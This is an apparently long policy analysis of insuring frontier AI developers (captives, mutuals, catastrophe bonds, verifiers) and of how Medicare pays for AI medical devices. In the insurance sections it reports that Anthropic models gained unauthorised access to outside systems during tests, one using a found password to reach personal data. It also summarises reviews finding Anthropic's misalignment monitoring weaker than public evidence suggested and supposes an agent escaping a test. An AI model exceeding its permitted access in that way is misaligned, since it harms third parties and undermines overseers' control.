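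Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. EconoFact notes that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds. The case was about pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, so it shows how large developers' legal bills can be, but not how dangerous their models are.

Anthropic disclosed more when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement and that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses, so Anthropic is acting as an insurer for whoever holds one.

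The company also warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies that sell shares tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over one they left out, so the unpaid part of the settlement is better evidence of a gap in coverage than the warning.

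Having little insurance doesn't make a developer judgment-proof. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That sum would pay the copyright settlement 87 times over. Anthropic could raise more by selling shares, but a disaster big enough to require that would probably destroy much of the company's value. It also has other obligations, including $750 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

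Anthropic would therefore bear the full cost of a $5 billion or $10 billion accident, so insurance couldn't give it a stronger financial reason to prevent one. Insurance could strengthen its incentive to prevent accidents too large for it to pay for, but insurers won't cover those. Smaller developers run out of money sooner, so ordinary insurance could do more to strengthen their incentives.

The other causes of carelessness that Trout lists, such as races for market share and overconfidence, also apply to frontier developers. Each developer has too little reason to pay for safety research that rivals can copy. If Trout is right, an insurer could still be useful to a very rich developer, but mainly as an inspector that doesn't share the founders' optimism.

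### Why a captive is not an outside check

Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay future claims, according to EconoFact. A company can do this formally through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The parent pays premiums to the captive, and the captive pays the parent's claims.

Captives have legitimate uses, such as making a company put money aside before anything goes wrong and letting it buy cover directly from reinsurers. But a captive that insures only its parent, known as a pure captive, can't judge risk independently. If it charges its parent $10 million for a risk that should cost $100 million, nobody outside the group loses when the claim arrives. Its underwriter would also find it harder than one at an ordinary insurer to refuse cover to a reckless customer, because the customer owns the captive.

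Self-insurance avoids moral hazard because the developer still bears its own losses. But if a law requires insurance and accepts a captive insurer, a developer could comply without any outsider examining its models. A reinsurer that took on a large share of the captive's risk would have a reason to examine them, although a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose not to buy reinsurance.

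### Could an underwriter judge a frontier model?

An underwriter would face much the same problem as METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own systems. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

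Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An underwriter who had read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

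More access helps, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anthropic later gave METR extensive unpublished data on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had made METR redact had several plausible interpretations. An insurer could see the redacted evidence without publishing it, but the ambiguity would still be a problem.

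"Low" is also too vague to set a premium. Reasonable people could describe either a 0.01% or a 1% annual chance of a full loss as low, but on a policy with a $10 billion limit, the first costs the insurer an average of $1 million a year and the second costs $100 million.

Weil replies that insurers don't need to know the exact probability. They need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can charge more where the evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of launch losses. The extra charge would act as a tax on opacity, because a developer could lower it by sharing better evidence. This is a good answer for risks that an insurer can afford to get wrong. Applied to METR's findings, it also suggests that if a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, the insurer should reassess the risk whenever the developer trains a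 stronger one.

Insurers could also learn from near misses. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then reached someone's personal information. CSIS proposes an incident database based on the American aviation authorities' collection of near-miss reports from pilots.

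Near misses show how often controls fail, but not what the worst failure would cost. Another essay published by AI Frontiers recommends estimating that cost by copying the federal terrorism insurance programme, which gives insurers detailed scenarios, such as a cyberattack on several cloud platforms, and has them estimate what they would pay. The exercise could show an insurer how much cover it can safely sell, but not how likely the scenarios are.

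### Two plans for compulsory insurance

Trout and Weil both want the law to make frontier developers buy insurance, but they would cover different risks.

Trout proposes that a legislature require only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic harm, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. The law would forbid pure captives, so the developers would need an outside insurer. With so few customers and such unusual risks, Trout expects the best result to be a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Trout considers a broad requirement with low coverage limits worse, because insurers would mostly handle routine claims.

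A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it could also make developers less careful themselves. If five developers shared the cost of a $10 billion accident equally, the one that caused it would pay $2 billion, whereas without insurance it might have paid the whole amount. Unless the mutual inspected its members and charged riskier ones more, it would make them less careful about any accident they could have paid for themselves.

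The mutual would need inspectors who could keep one member's secrets from the others. If it were the only insurer and developers couldn't legally operate without cover, five established companies could also use it to keep out a sixth. That is a good reason for a regulator to review refusals of cover.

Weil's plan relies on competition. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess the risk and base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer has released the model. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A major new training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), would trigger a new assessment.

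Competition may discourage insurers from vetting developers thoroughly. Developers would choose and pay their insurers, and an insurer that asked fewer questions could win business, as happened with cyber insurance. Weil expects insurers that charge too little to lose money on claims. That check works for frequent losses, but an insurer can underprice a rare disaster for many years before anyone notices.

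Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect extremely unlikely catastrophes, because an insurer that couldn't pay for one would have no more to lose than a paid auditor. The insurance requirement would therefore apply to harms that private capital can cover. Weil adds that the precautions against those harms, such as preventing the theft of models and containing them during tests, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. That is plausible for break-ins by AI agents but much less so for copyright, and if copyright claims remain the most expensive kind, insurers will give them the most attention.

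To address catastrophic risk, Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $1 million of damage, but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The court could add $1 billion, the expected damage from the disaster the developer risked. The developer would then pay for its recklessness before a disaster left it unable to pay. But the court would have to estimate that 1%, which is at least as hard for a judge as for an underwriter.

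### Insurance depends on who is liable

A liability insurer pays only when the law holds its customer responsible. If victims have to prove that a developer was careless, many could lose their cases, because there is little agreement on what a careful developer would do. Compulsory insurance would then protect people less than its coverage limit suggests.

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would fix this. It could also make insurance easier to price. Mark Geistfeld, a tort law scholar at New York University, has argued that insurers charge more when they can't predict how courts will apply a legal rule. Under strict liability, an insurer would still have to estimate how often a model causes harm, but not what a jury will think was reasonable.

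Trout, who also favours strict liability, thinks insurers would regulate better if the law made one party responsible for the whole loss. Making the developer solely responsible would let its insurer see all the claims in one place. But a business that used the model recklessly would then have less to fear from a lawsuit. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove which company's model had harmed them, which could be difficult after a cyberattack.

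### Catastrophe bonds

If insurers don't have enough money, developers could raise it from investors. Reinsurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes by issuing catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version for AI in which the developer would set up a separate legal entity and investors would put money into it. The entity would keep the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors interest each year. After a disaster, the money would go toward paying for the damage. Unlike an insurer, the entity would hold the full amount from the start, so it couldn't run out of funds by selling too many policies.

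The essay assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. It estimates that they would want interest of 10% to 14%, enough to cover that loss and pay them four to six times as much again for taking a poorly understood risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The essay calls this a floor and suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The top of the initial range, $500 million, is a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

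A developer with worse safety practices would pay a surcharge, based on an independent index of catastrophic risk. But Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, so even doubling a $10 million payment would hardly affect it. The bonds would need to be much larger for the surcharge to matter. Producing the index would also require the judgements that METR found difficult, and if developers paid for it, whoever produced it could face the same pressure to be lenient as a credit rating agency.

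The parties would have to agree on what counts as a disaster. They could wait for a court to award damages, which would be accurate but slow. They could base payment on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, which would be faster but might miss a real disaster or trigger payment for a harmless event. Or they could base payment on AI losses across the industry passing a threshold, though a careless developer would then benefit from its rivals' good records.

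Investors may also dislike that an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall just as the bonds lost their value, whereas a hurricane has little effect on share prices. The essay argues that if no one bought the bonds, that would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers have assumed. It could equally mean that investors already own enough technology shares.

### What nuclear and terrorism insurance would look like for AI

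The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the American nuclear scheme, which combines private insurance with a promise from the whole industry.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million since January 2024 |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of every participating reactor, wherever the accident was | Up to about $158 million per reactor since October 2023, at no more than about $25 million a year |
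| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Nobody has ever had to use it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial plant, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

In return, the law caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, so nuclear safety can't depend on insurance alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every plant, which makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

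AI has far fewer companies to share the cost than the nuclear industry does. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, about half the copyright settlement. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion, or about 2% of the money Anthropic has on hand. The richest developers could afford that today. But a promise to pay later is worth less if a disaster ruins several developers at once, and their incomes are much less steady than those of electricity companies. Weil favours a version of this arrangement because it would give each developer a stake in how careful its rivals are.

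The terrorism scheme relies more on taxpayers. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to bring them back. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year.

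The terrorism scheme would be a worse model for making developers careful. Office owners don't cause terrorist attacks, so protecting them creates little moral hazard, but a developer's decisions affect the chance of an AI disaster. The federal government also charges nothing in advance for its share of terrorism losses. A copy of the scheme would therefore subsidise risky development unless the government charged developers for its backing and charged riskier ones more. To do that, it would have to assess the models itself. Even $100 billion would be small next to the losses in the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

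### Licensed verifiers

Several legislators would rather have private organisations check developers than insure them. The government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify that developers meet those goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and a nonprofit called Fathom has turned a similar proposal into model legislation.

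The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. In October, while the bill was still pending, a draft written by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the act that would have overridden a good deal of state law. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

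California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. That spring, Connecticut went further than any other state by enacting a multi-year pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it.

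Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them, and would prefer lenient ones. The legal protection that comes with certification would make this worse, because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate. The government could revoke the licence of an IVO that was too lenient, but it would need enough expertise to recognise leniency, and the argument for IVOs starts from the claim that government lacks that expertise.

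This objection applies strongly to SB 813 but less to IVOs in general. A government could assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a levy on the industry, which would stop developers from shopping around without requiring officials to repeat every audit. An IVO can also require a precaution without holding billions of dollars or knowing the probability of a disaster. For the most extreme risks, where Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor, an assigned IVO with no insurance role looks at least as good as an insurer. Insurers have the better incentive when they can pay for the losses, and Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to include them.

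Licensing could also settle what an evaluator may see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An IVO that reported to federal overseers could give them the full evidence without publishing it.

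## How does Medicare decide whether to pay for an AI device?

A company that sells AI to American hospitals can't choose who makes Medicare's payment decisions, whereas AI developers can often choose the insurer or auditor that examines them. After the FDA authorises the company's device, four more decisions determine whether a hospital gets paid for using it on a Medicare patient.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence |
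|---|---|---|
| Does the law let Medicare pay for this kind of service? | Congress wrote the benefit categories, and CMS applies them | What the product does and who provides it |
| Will Medicare cover it? | CMS for the whole country, or a regional contractor for its area | Studies of whether it helps patients like Medicare's |
| Which code do providers use to bill for it? | Usually a panel of the American Medical Association (AMA), sometimes CMS | Published studies and signs that doctors use it |
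| How much does Medicare pay? | CMS, or the contractors where CMS sets no national rate | Costs, estimated from invoices and past claims |

### Why accuracy is not enough

Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. For software that analyses scans, the main evidence is usually a measure of its accuracy.

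In October 2026 the FDA cleared a program from Elucid that uses a CT scan to estimate whether a narrowed artery is limiting blood flow to the heart. Doctors traditionally measure this by threading a pressure wire into the artery. *FFR-CT Software Gets FDA Clearance* (Hodson, 2026) reports that in the study behind the clearance, the program caught 92.2% of real problems (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 93.1% of healthy cases (its specificity).

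Suppose a hospital used the program on 1,000 patients, 300 of whom had limited blood flow, and it performed equally well. It would catch about 277 of the 300, miss about 23, and raise false alarms for about 48 of the other 700. That is a good result for a test, but it doesn't show that the patients had fewer heart attacks or that their doctors treated them differently because of the program.

The law firm WSGR wrote in a July 2026 client alert that Medicare and private insurers increasingly expect developers to show "meaningful clinical utility" as well as accuracy. A test has clinical utility if using its results leaves patients better off. Accuracy is necessary for that but doesn't guarantee it, because a doctor might have made the same decision without the test or have no better treatment to offer.

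### Benefit category and coverage

By law, Medicare can pay only for certain kinds of service, such as hospital care, doctors' services and diagnostic tests. Software is not one of them, but a program that analyses a patient's scan can usually qualify as part of a diagnostic test. An app that someone buys for personal use generally can't. Medicare also generally doesn't pay to screen people without symptoms unless the law specifically allows it, as it does for mammograms.

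CMS has some freedom to fit new products into existing categories. In 2025 it introduced billing codes for certain digital mental health treatments, and in 2026 it extended the policy to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But better trial results would not help a product that doesn't fit any category.

A product that passes this stage must still meet the "reasonable and necessary" requirement. CMS can decide whether it does through a national coverage determination, which typically takes about nine months. CMS reviews the published evidence, proposes a decision, takes public comments and then issues a final decision. It gives most weight to well-designed studies that measure patients' health and include people of Medicare age. CMS completes only a few of these reviews a year.

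Regional contractors make most of the other decisions. A contractor can publish its conditions for payment in a local coverage determination, so Medicare may pay for an analysis in one state but not in another. Where no written policy exists, the contractor can judge claims one at a time, so a hospital can bill Medicare but can't be sure it will be paid.

CMS can also cover a service on condition that researchers collect more evidence, an approach called coverage with evidence development. Since 2012, for example, it has required hospitals that replace heart valves through a catheter to enter their patients in a national registry. This approach would suit an AI device with good accuracy data but little evidence about its effect on patients' health. However, collecting the data and following the patients is extra work for hospitals.

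### Codes and rates

The AMA publishes the main set of billing codes, known as CPT codes. Its 2027 edition has 299 new codes, 10 of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*).

The AMA's panel can give a new service a temporary code if there are signs of serious research or clinical interest. The code lets payers and researchers count how often doctors use the service, and it expires after five years unless the panel renews it. For a permanent code, the FDA must have authorised any device that needs authorisation, many doctors across the country must provide the service, and published studies must support it. The requirement for wide use is difficult for developers to meet, because hospitals may not use a product widely until Medicare pays for it.

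The AMA also classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Roughly, assistive software points something out to a doctor, augmentative software measures or analyses something for the doctor to interpret, and autonomous software reaches a conclusion itself. From 2027 the classification will depend on what the software produces and how doctors use it, and no longer on the "work performed by the machine".

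Medicare may already pay for the work a new product does. Software that looks for lung nodules on a CT scan, for example, does part of a radiologist's existing job. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola gives possible duplication of existing codes as a key reason for CMS's reluctance to pay extra for the software.

Even when an AI device has a billing code, the rate depends on where the patient receives the service. Medicare pays doctors according to the work a service takes, the cost of running the practice, and the cost of malpractice insurance. The doctor's work is usually the largest part, so Medicare pays little under this formula for software that replaces that work.

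CMS had to decide how to pay for code 92229, which covers software that analyses photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. An AMA committee recommended counting a $25 fee for each use of the AI as a cost. CMS refused in its rule for 2021 and let its contractors set the price. For 2022 it set a national rate by copying the values of code 92325, which is for modifying a contact lens. WSGR says that payment for software under this method is generally low, partly because CMS relies on surveys of doctors' costs from the late 2000s.

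Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments differently. CMS puts each service into a payment group with others that are clinically similar and cost about the same. If it doesn't yet have enough claims to know what a new service costs, it can put the service in a New Technology group, which covers a set range of costs. Group 1511, for example, is for services that cost between $901 and $1,000, and Medicare pays the midpoint, $950.50.

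CMS can lower a payment rate once it has claims data. In 2020 it cut the outpatient payment for an earlier program, which estimated blood flow to the heart, from $1,450.50 to $950.50 after claims suggested that the program cost hospitals less than CMS had assumed.

### Coronary plaque analysis, from temporary code to permanent code

Plaque is the fatty and calcified material that builds up in arteries. A doctor can see on a CT scan how much an artery has narrowed, but measuring the amount and type of plaque by hand is slow. Several companies sell AI that takes these measurements. They may matter because plaque can rupture and cause a heart attack even where the artery hasn't narrowed much.

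In January 2021 the AMA introduced temporary codes for the service, numbered 0623T to 0626T. One was for the whole service, and the others were for preparing and sending the scan, analysing it by computer, and having a doctor review the results. In late 2022 CMS put the computer analysis in payment group 1511, at $950.50. CMS set this rate about two years before Medicare's contractors began to publish detailed coverage policies for the service.

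Those local policies, which several contractors adopted in late 2024, mainly specify which patients should have the analysis. They broadly cover people with chest pain whose scan shows some narrowing but no severe blockage, and they don't cover screening people without symptoms. These limits make sense if a test is meant to change treatment. The plaque measurement might lead a patient with moderate narrowing to start a stronger cholesterol drug, but it probably wouldn't for a patient with clear arteries, and a patient with a severe blockage needs other tests anyway.

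In January 2026, as the five years ran out, permanent code 75577 replaced the temporary codes. It describes an augmentative analysis that a doctor interprets. CMS kept the service in group 1511, so the outpatient rate for 2026 is still $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025).

CMS pays a hospital much more for the software's analysis of a coronary artery CT scan than for the scan itself. The scan is in a payment group with a 2026 rate of $356.43, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). The analysis accounts for almost three-quarters of the combined payment, but the hospital has to pay the software company out of it.

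Medicare also pays the hospital the same amount whichever company's software it uses, even if one program measures plaque more accurately than another. A developer with better evidence might persuade a contractor to cover more patients, but rivals using the same billing code could benefit too.

### Add-on payments for hospital inpatients

Medicare generally pays a hospital a single sum for an inpatient's stay, based on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is. Using a new AI program doesn't change that sum, so the program reduces the hospital's margin unless it saves money elsewhere.

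CMS can temporarily soften this with a new technology add-on payment. For most devices, the payment is the smaller of these two amounts:

- 65% of the cost of the technology
- 65% of the amount by which the cost of the whole stay exceeds Medicare's standard payment

If the stay costs no more than the standard payment, the hospital gets no add-on.

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, CMS approved an add-on payment for Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, software that analyses CT scans for a range of urgent problems and flags patients who may need attention first. Aidoc announced the payment under the name CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

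The maximum is $137.53 a case, according to ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. That is 65% of an average cost of about $212. The table shows what a hospital would receive for three stays with a hypothetical standard payment of $12,000.

| Cost of the stay | Excess over $12,000 | 65% of the excess | Add-on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,900 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $12,100 | $100 | $65 | $65 |
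| $13,000 | $1,000 | $650 | $137.53 |

Even in the third case, the hospital pays about $74 of the software's average cost. The add-on reduces the hospital's cost but never makes the software profitable in itself, whereas an outpatient rate can exceed what the hospital pays the vendor. The add-on is also much smaller than the first one for AI software, which paid up to $1,040 a case in fiscal 2021 for a program that detects strokes.

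CMS expects Medicare's total extra payments for cases involving new technologies to rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027, though most of these technologies are not AI.

### The end of the breakthrough shortcut

To get an add-on payment, a company normally has to show that its technology is new, that the standard payment is too low to cover it, and that it is a substantial clinical improvement on existing options. A diagnostic device can meet the last requirement by detecting a condition earlier, or in patients whom existing tests miss, but the company must also have evidence that the diagnosis changes how doctors manage the patient.

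Since fiscal 2021, devices with the FDA's breakthrough status had been able to skip much of this. Health Policy Alternatives' *Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026) explains that Medicare accepted that status in place of proof of newness and substantial clinical improvement. The company still had to show that the device was costly enough.

This gave the designation too much weight. The FDA grants breakthrough status while a device is still in development, if there is a reasonable expectation that it could diagnose or treat a serious condition more effectively. Medicare was treating that expectation as a demonstrated result.

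CMS ended the arrangement in its inpatient rule of 31 July 2026. Starting with applications for fiscal 2028, every applicant must show substantial clinical improvement. The change takes effect on 1 October 2027, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

Triage software is an example of what the new requirement could involve. A program that moves an urgent scan to the top of the radiologist's list might get it read half an hour sooner. A study of reading times would establish that, but the patient benefits only if the medical team then acts sooner and the earlier treatment helps. To show that benefit, the company would need to follow patients after their scans are read, ideally comparing them with similar patients whose scans waited in the ordinary queue.

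The case against the change is reasonable. A technology generally counts as new for only two to three years after it reaches the market, so a company that starts its trial after FDA clearance could use up most of that time before it has results. Large companies can more easily afford to run the trial before clearance than small ones can. But a hospital that gets an add-on for a device with no proven benefit is spending public money on something that may not help patients, and the add-on may expire before anyone finds out.

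### RAPID and evidence that both agencies accept

RAPID, the joint CMS and FDA pathway for breakthrough devices, addresses the same delay by letting a developer plan one study for both agencies. Medicare's evidence requirement still applies.

Without such an agreement, a developer might run an accuracy study for the FDA and learn only after clearance that CMS wants evidence about patients' health, which could take years to collect in a second study. RAPID could also cut the wait for national coverage after authorisation to about two months, from roughly nine under an ordinary national review.

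Since the same evidence has to support a finding that the device is reasonable and necessary, a study that measures only accuracy often won't be enough. A program that flags internal bleeding, for example, might need a trial that includes many patients over 65 and measures complications, length of stay or deaths. The developer takes a risk by agreeing to such a trial, because it could show that an accurate program doesn't help patients.

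RAPID will probably apply to only a small part of the AI market, because most AI devices that analyse scans don't have breakthrough status. Developers of ordinary 510(k) devices will still have to deal with CMS or its contractors separately. RAPID also settles only coverage, so a device could have national coverage while its maker waits for a suitable billing code, or have a code with a payment rate so low that hospitals don't use the device.

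### Software as a Medical Service

In July 2026 CMS proposed a way to deal with the payment problem for hospital outpatients. It said its payment systems were "designed for services relying on material resources", such as staff time, equipment and supplies. An algorithm may be expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to run again, and hospitals may buy it by annual subscription, licence or per-use fee. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, describes the proposal.

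CMS would first rename the category from "software as a service", which in the technology industry means ordinary cloud software, to Software as a Medical Service (SaMS). The new term refers to software that supports clinical decisions by analysing patient data with an algorithm, and excludes billing software and electronic records. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) lists examples including retinal analysis, fracture-risk models, measurements of brain MRI scans, and estimates of heart risk from an electrocardiogram.

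The proposal would apply the new name to 36 existing billing codes. CMS would move 21 of them from clinical payment groups to New Technology groups at roughly their 2026 rates. One is code C8001, for software that turns a patient's scans into a 3D model of the anatomy before surgery. ACR reports that CMS would move it from the lowest group for diagnostic tests to New Technology group 1503, for services costing $101 to $200.

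Codes already in New Technology groups would stay there, and ACR notes that CMS would not reset their rates using current claims. For 2027, that would protect software such as plaque analysis from a cut like the one CMS made in 2020. CMS would leave alone the codes it currently pays for only in some circumstances, because it thought moving them could disrupt patients' access.

CMS would also attach a new label, O1, to the codes in these groups. The label would let CMS track software claims separately from claims for other new technologies, and would entitle the hospital to a separate payment for each analysis.

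CMS would also take 10 codes for algorithms that reanalyse existing test results, such as genetic data, off the laboratory fee schedule. It reasons that the work doesn't need a certified laboratory once the original test is complete. Medicare would instead pay hospitals through New Technology groups, and the contractors would set payment rates for doctors.

CMS asked for comments on whether to pay less when a hospital bills for several analyses at once, which could matter a lot to developers. Suppose a hospital runs two programs on the same heart scan, one with a rate of $950.50 and the other $650.50. Under the O1 label as proposed, it would receive both rates in full, or $1,601. Under the usual discount for multiple procedures, it would receive the higher rate in full and half of the lower one, or $1,275.75.

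CMS has a good reason to consider the discount. If a hospital earns a separate payment for every analysis and the vendor charges a fee for every use, both earn more by running more software on the same scan. Discoveries in Health Policy reports that CMS raised concerns about such per-use fees, which can encourage more use. But a discount would also cut payment when a patient needs both analyses.

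The SaMS proposal, which Discoveries in Health Policy calls a "holding pen", is temporary. It would set interim rates close to last year's prices, without adjusting for each program's performance or the quality of its evidence. WSGR thinks the permanent method may tie payment more closely to patients' results. It also notes that CMS is not proposing to pay for medical AI in general, since each service would still need its own code.

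CMS issued its final outpatient rule for 2027 on 3 November 2026. Muoio's (2026) report in Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, focuses on hospital rates, drug discounts and payments to off-campus clinics, and describes the changes hospitals opposed most as moderated but "largely intact". The report doesn't establish that CMS adopted the SaMS plan, so the groups, label and rates described above are best read as proposals. Developers can check what applies in 2027 by looking up their device's billing code in the final rule's payment tables.

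### Other ways to pay for medical software

Congress could take much of the decision away from CMS. The Health Tech Investment Act would place software services in New Technology groups based on the costs manufacturers report, and stop CMS from moving them for at least five years. It would apply only to software in devices the FDA has cleared or approved. Neither the House nor the Senate version had left committee when WSGR described the bill in July 2026.

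Five years of predictable payment would help a company recover the cost of a trial. But relying on the manufacturer's figures would weaken the check on price, and the guaranteed payments would continue even if the trial failed. A law could address both problems by requiring independent cost data and making the later years of payment depend on the trial's results.

CMS is testing a model called ACCESS that pays for results from technology that helps people manage chronic illness. It gives care organisations recurring payments and reduces them if patients don't meet specified health goals. This suits a condition such as high blood pressure, which a clinic can measure every few weeks. It would be much harder to apply to plaque analysis, where the result that matters is a heart attack that may happen ten years later or not at all.

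The Trump administration was still developing its broader plans for paying for medical AI in December 2026, when Axios published *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026). According to the article, guaranteed payment could change how providers deliver care as well as how many of them use AI devices.

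## Do payment rules make medical AI safer?

Payment rules could make medical AI safer if developers ran better studies to win payment, or if hospitals used AI only on patients it helps. Researchers know a fair amount about which AI services doctors bill for, much less about whether patients are better off, and very little about whether developers changed anything to get paid.

### Which AI services doctors bill for

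Researchers can count AI use by searching insurance claims for the billing codes for AI services. Wu and colleagues did this for commercially insured Americans in *NEJM AI* and found that most use came from a few services. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among about 16 million insured adults. Doctors used the software on only 8,272 of them between 2018 and 2023, or about one in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 services to 6,939, and three-quarters of the total was FFR-CT, software that estimates from a CT scan whether a narrowed artery is limiting blood flow to the heart.

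Use is higher in Medicare, whose patients are older. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that annual claims rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023. But one research project may explain much of that increase. Claims jumped in the third quarter of 2023, when the Mayo Clinic was running a trial of software that looks for heart problems in an electrocardiogram. In Minnesota, where Mayo is based, nearly 13,000 of every million people in Medicare received AI-enabled care that year, compared with 136 in Vermont.

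Medicare refuses many claims for AI services. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of 83,392 AI services that radiologists billed to Medicare between 2018 and 2023. Medicare paid for 39,535, of which 35,845 were FFR-CT and fewer than 3,700 were all other AI services combined. The researchers couldn't tell why Medicare refused the other claims. Some refusals may have screened out AI that wouldn't have helped the patient, but others may reflect incomplete paperwork or differences between regional contractors.

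Claims also don't show the use of AI that has no billing code of its own. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by the end of September 2025, but only three had permanent codes and more than 20 had temporary ones, according to *Who will pay for AI in health care?* (Palmer, 2026). These counts don't give the share of devices that Medicare pays for, because several competing products can use the same code and Medicare pays for some software as part of another service.

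Access to FFR-CT has been uneven. Hospitals that billed Medicare for it were larger and more profitable than those that didn't, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (2024). The patients who got it were more likely to be male and White, and less likely to be on Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) or to receive disability benefits.

### Has payment led to better evidence?

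Few developers test whether their devices improve patients' health. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registries and journals for studies of all 1,357 devices. Only 34 devices had a registered prospective trial, which researchers plan in advance and then carry out on new patients. Manufacturers ran 94% of those trials, and 82% of the trials measured accuracy or other technical performance, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Researchers had tested just three devices on outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

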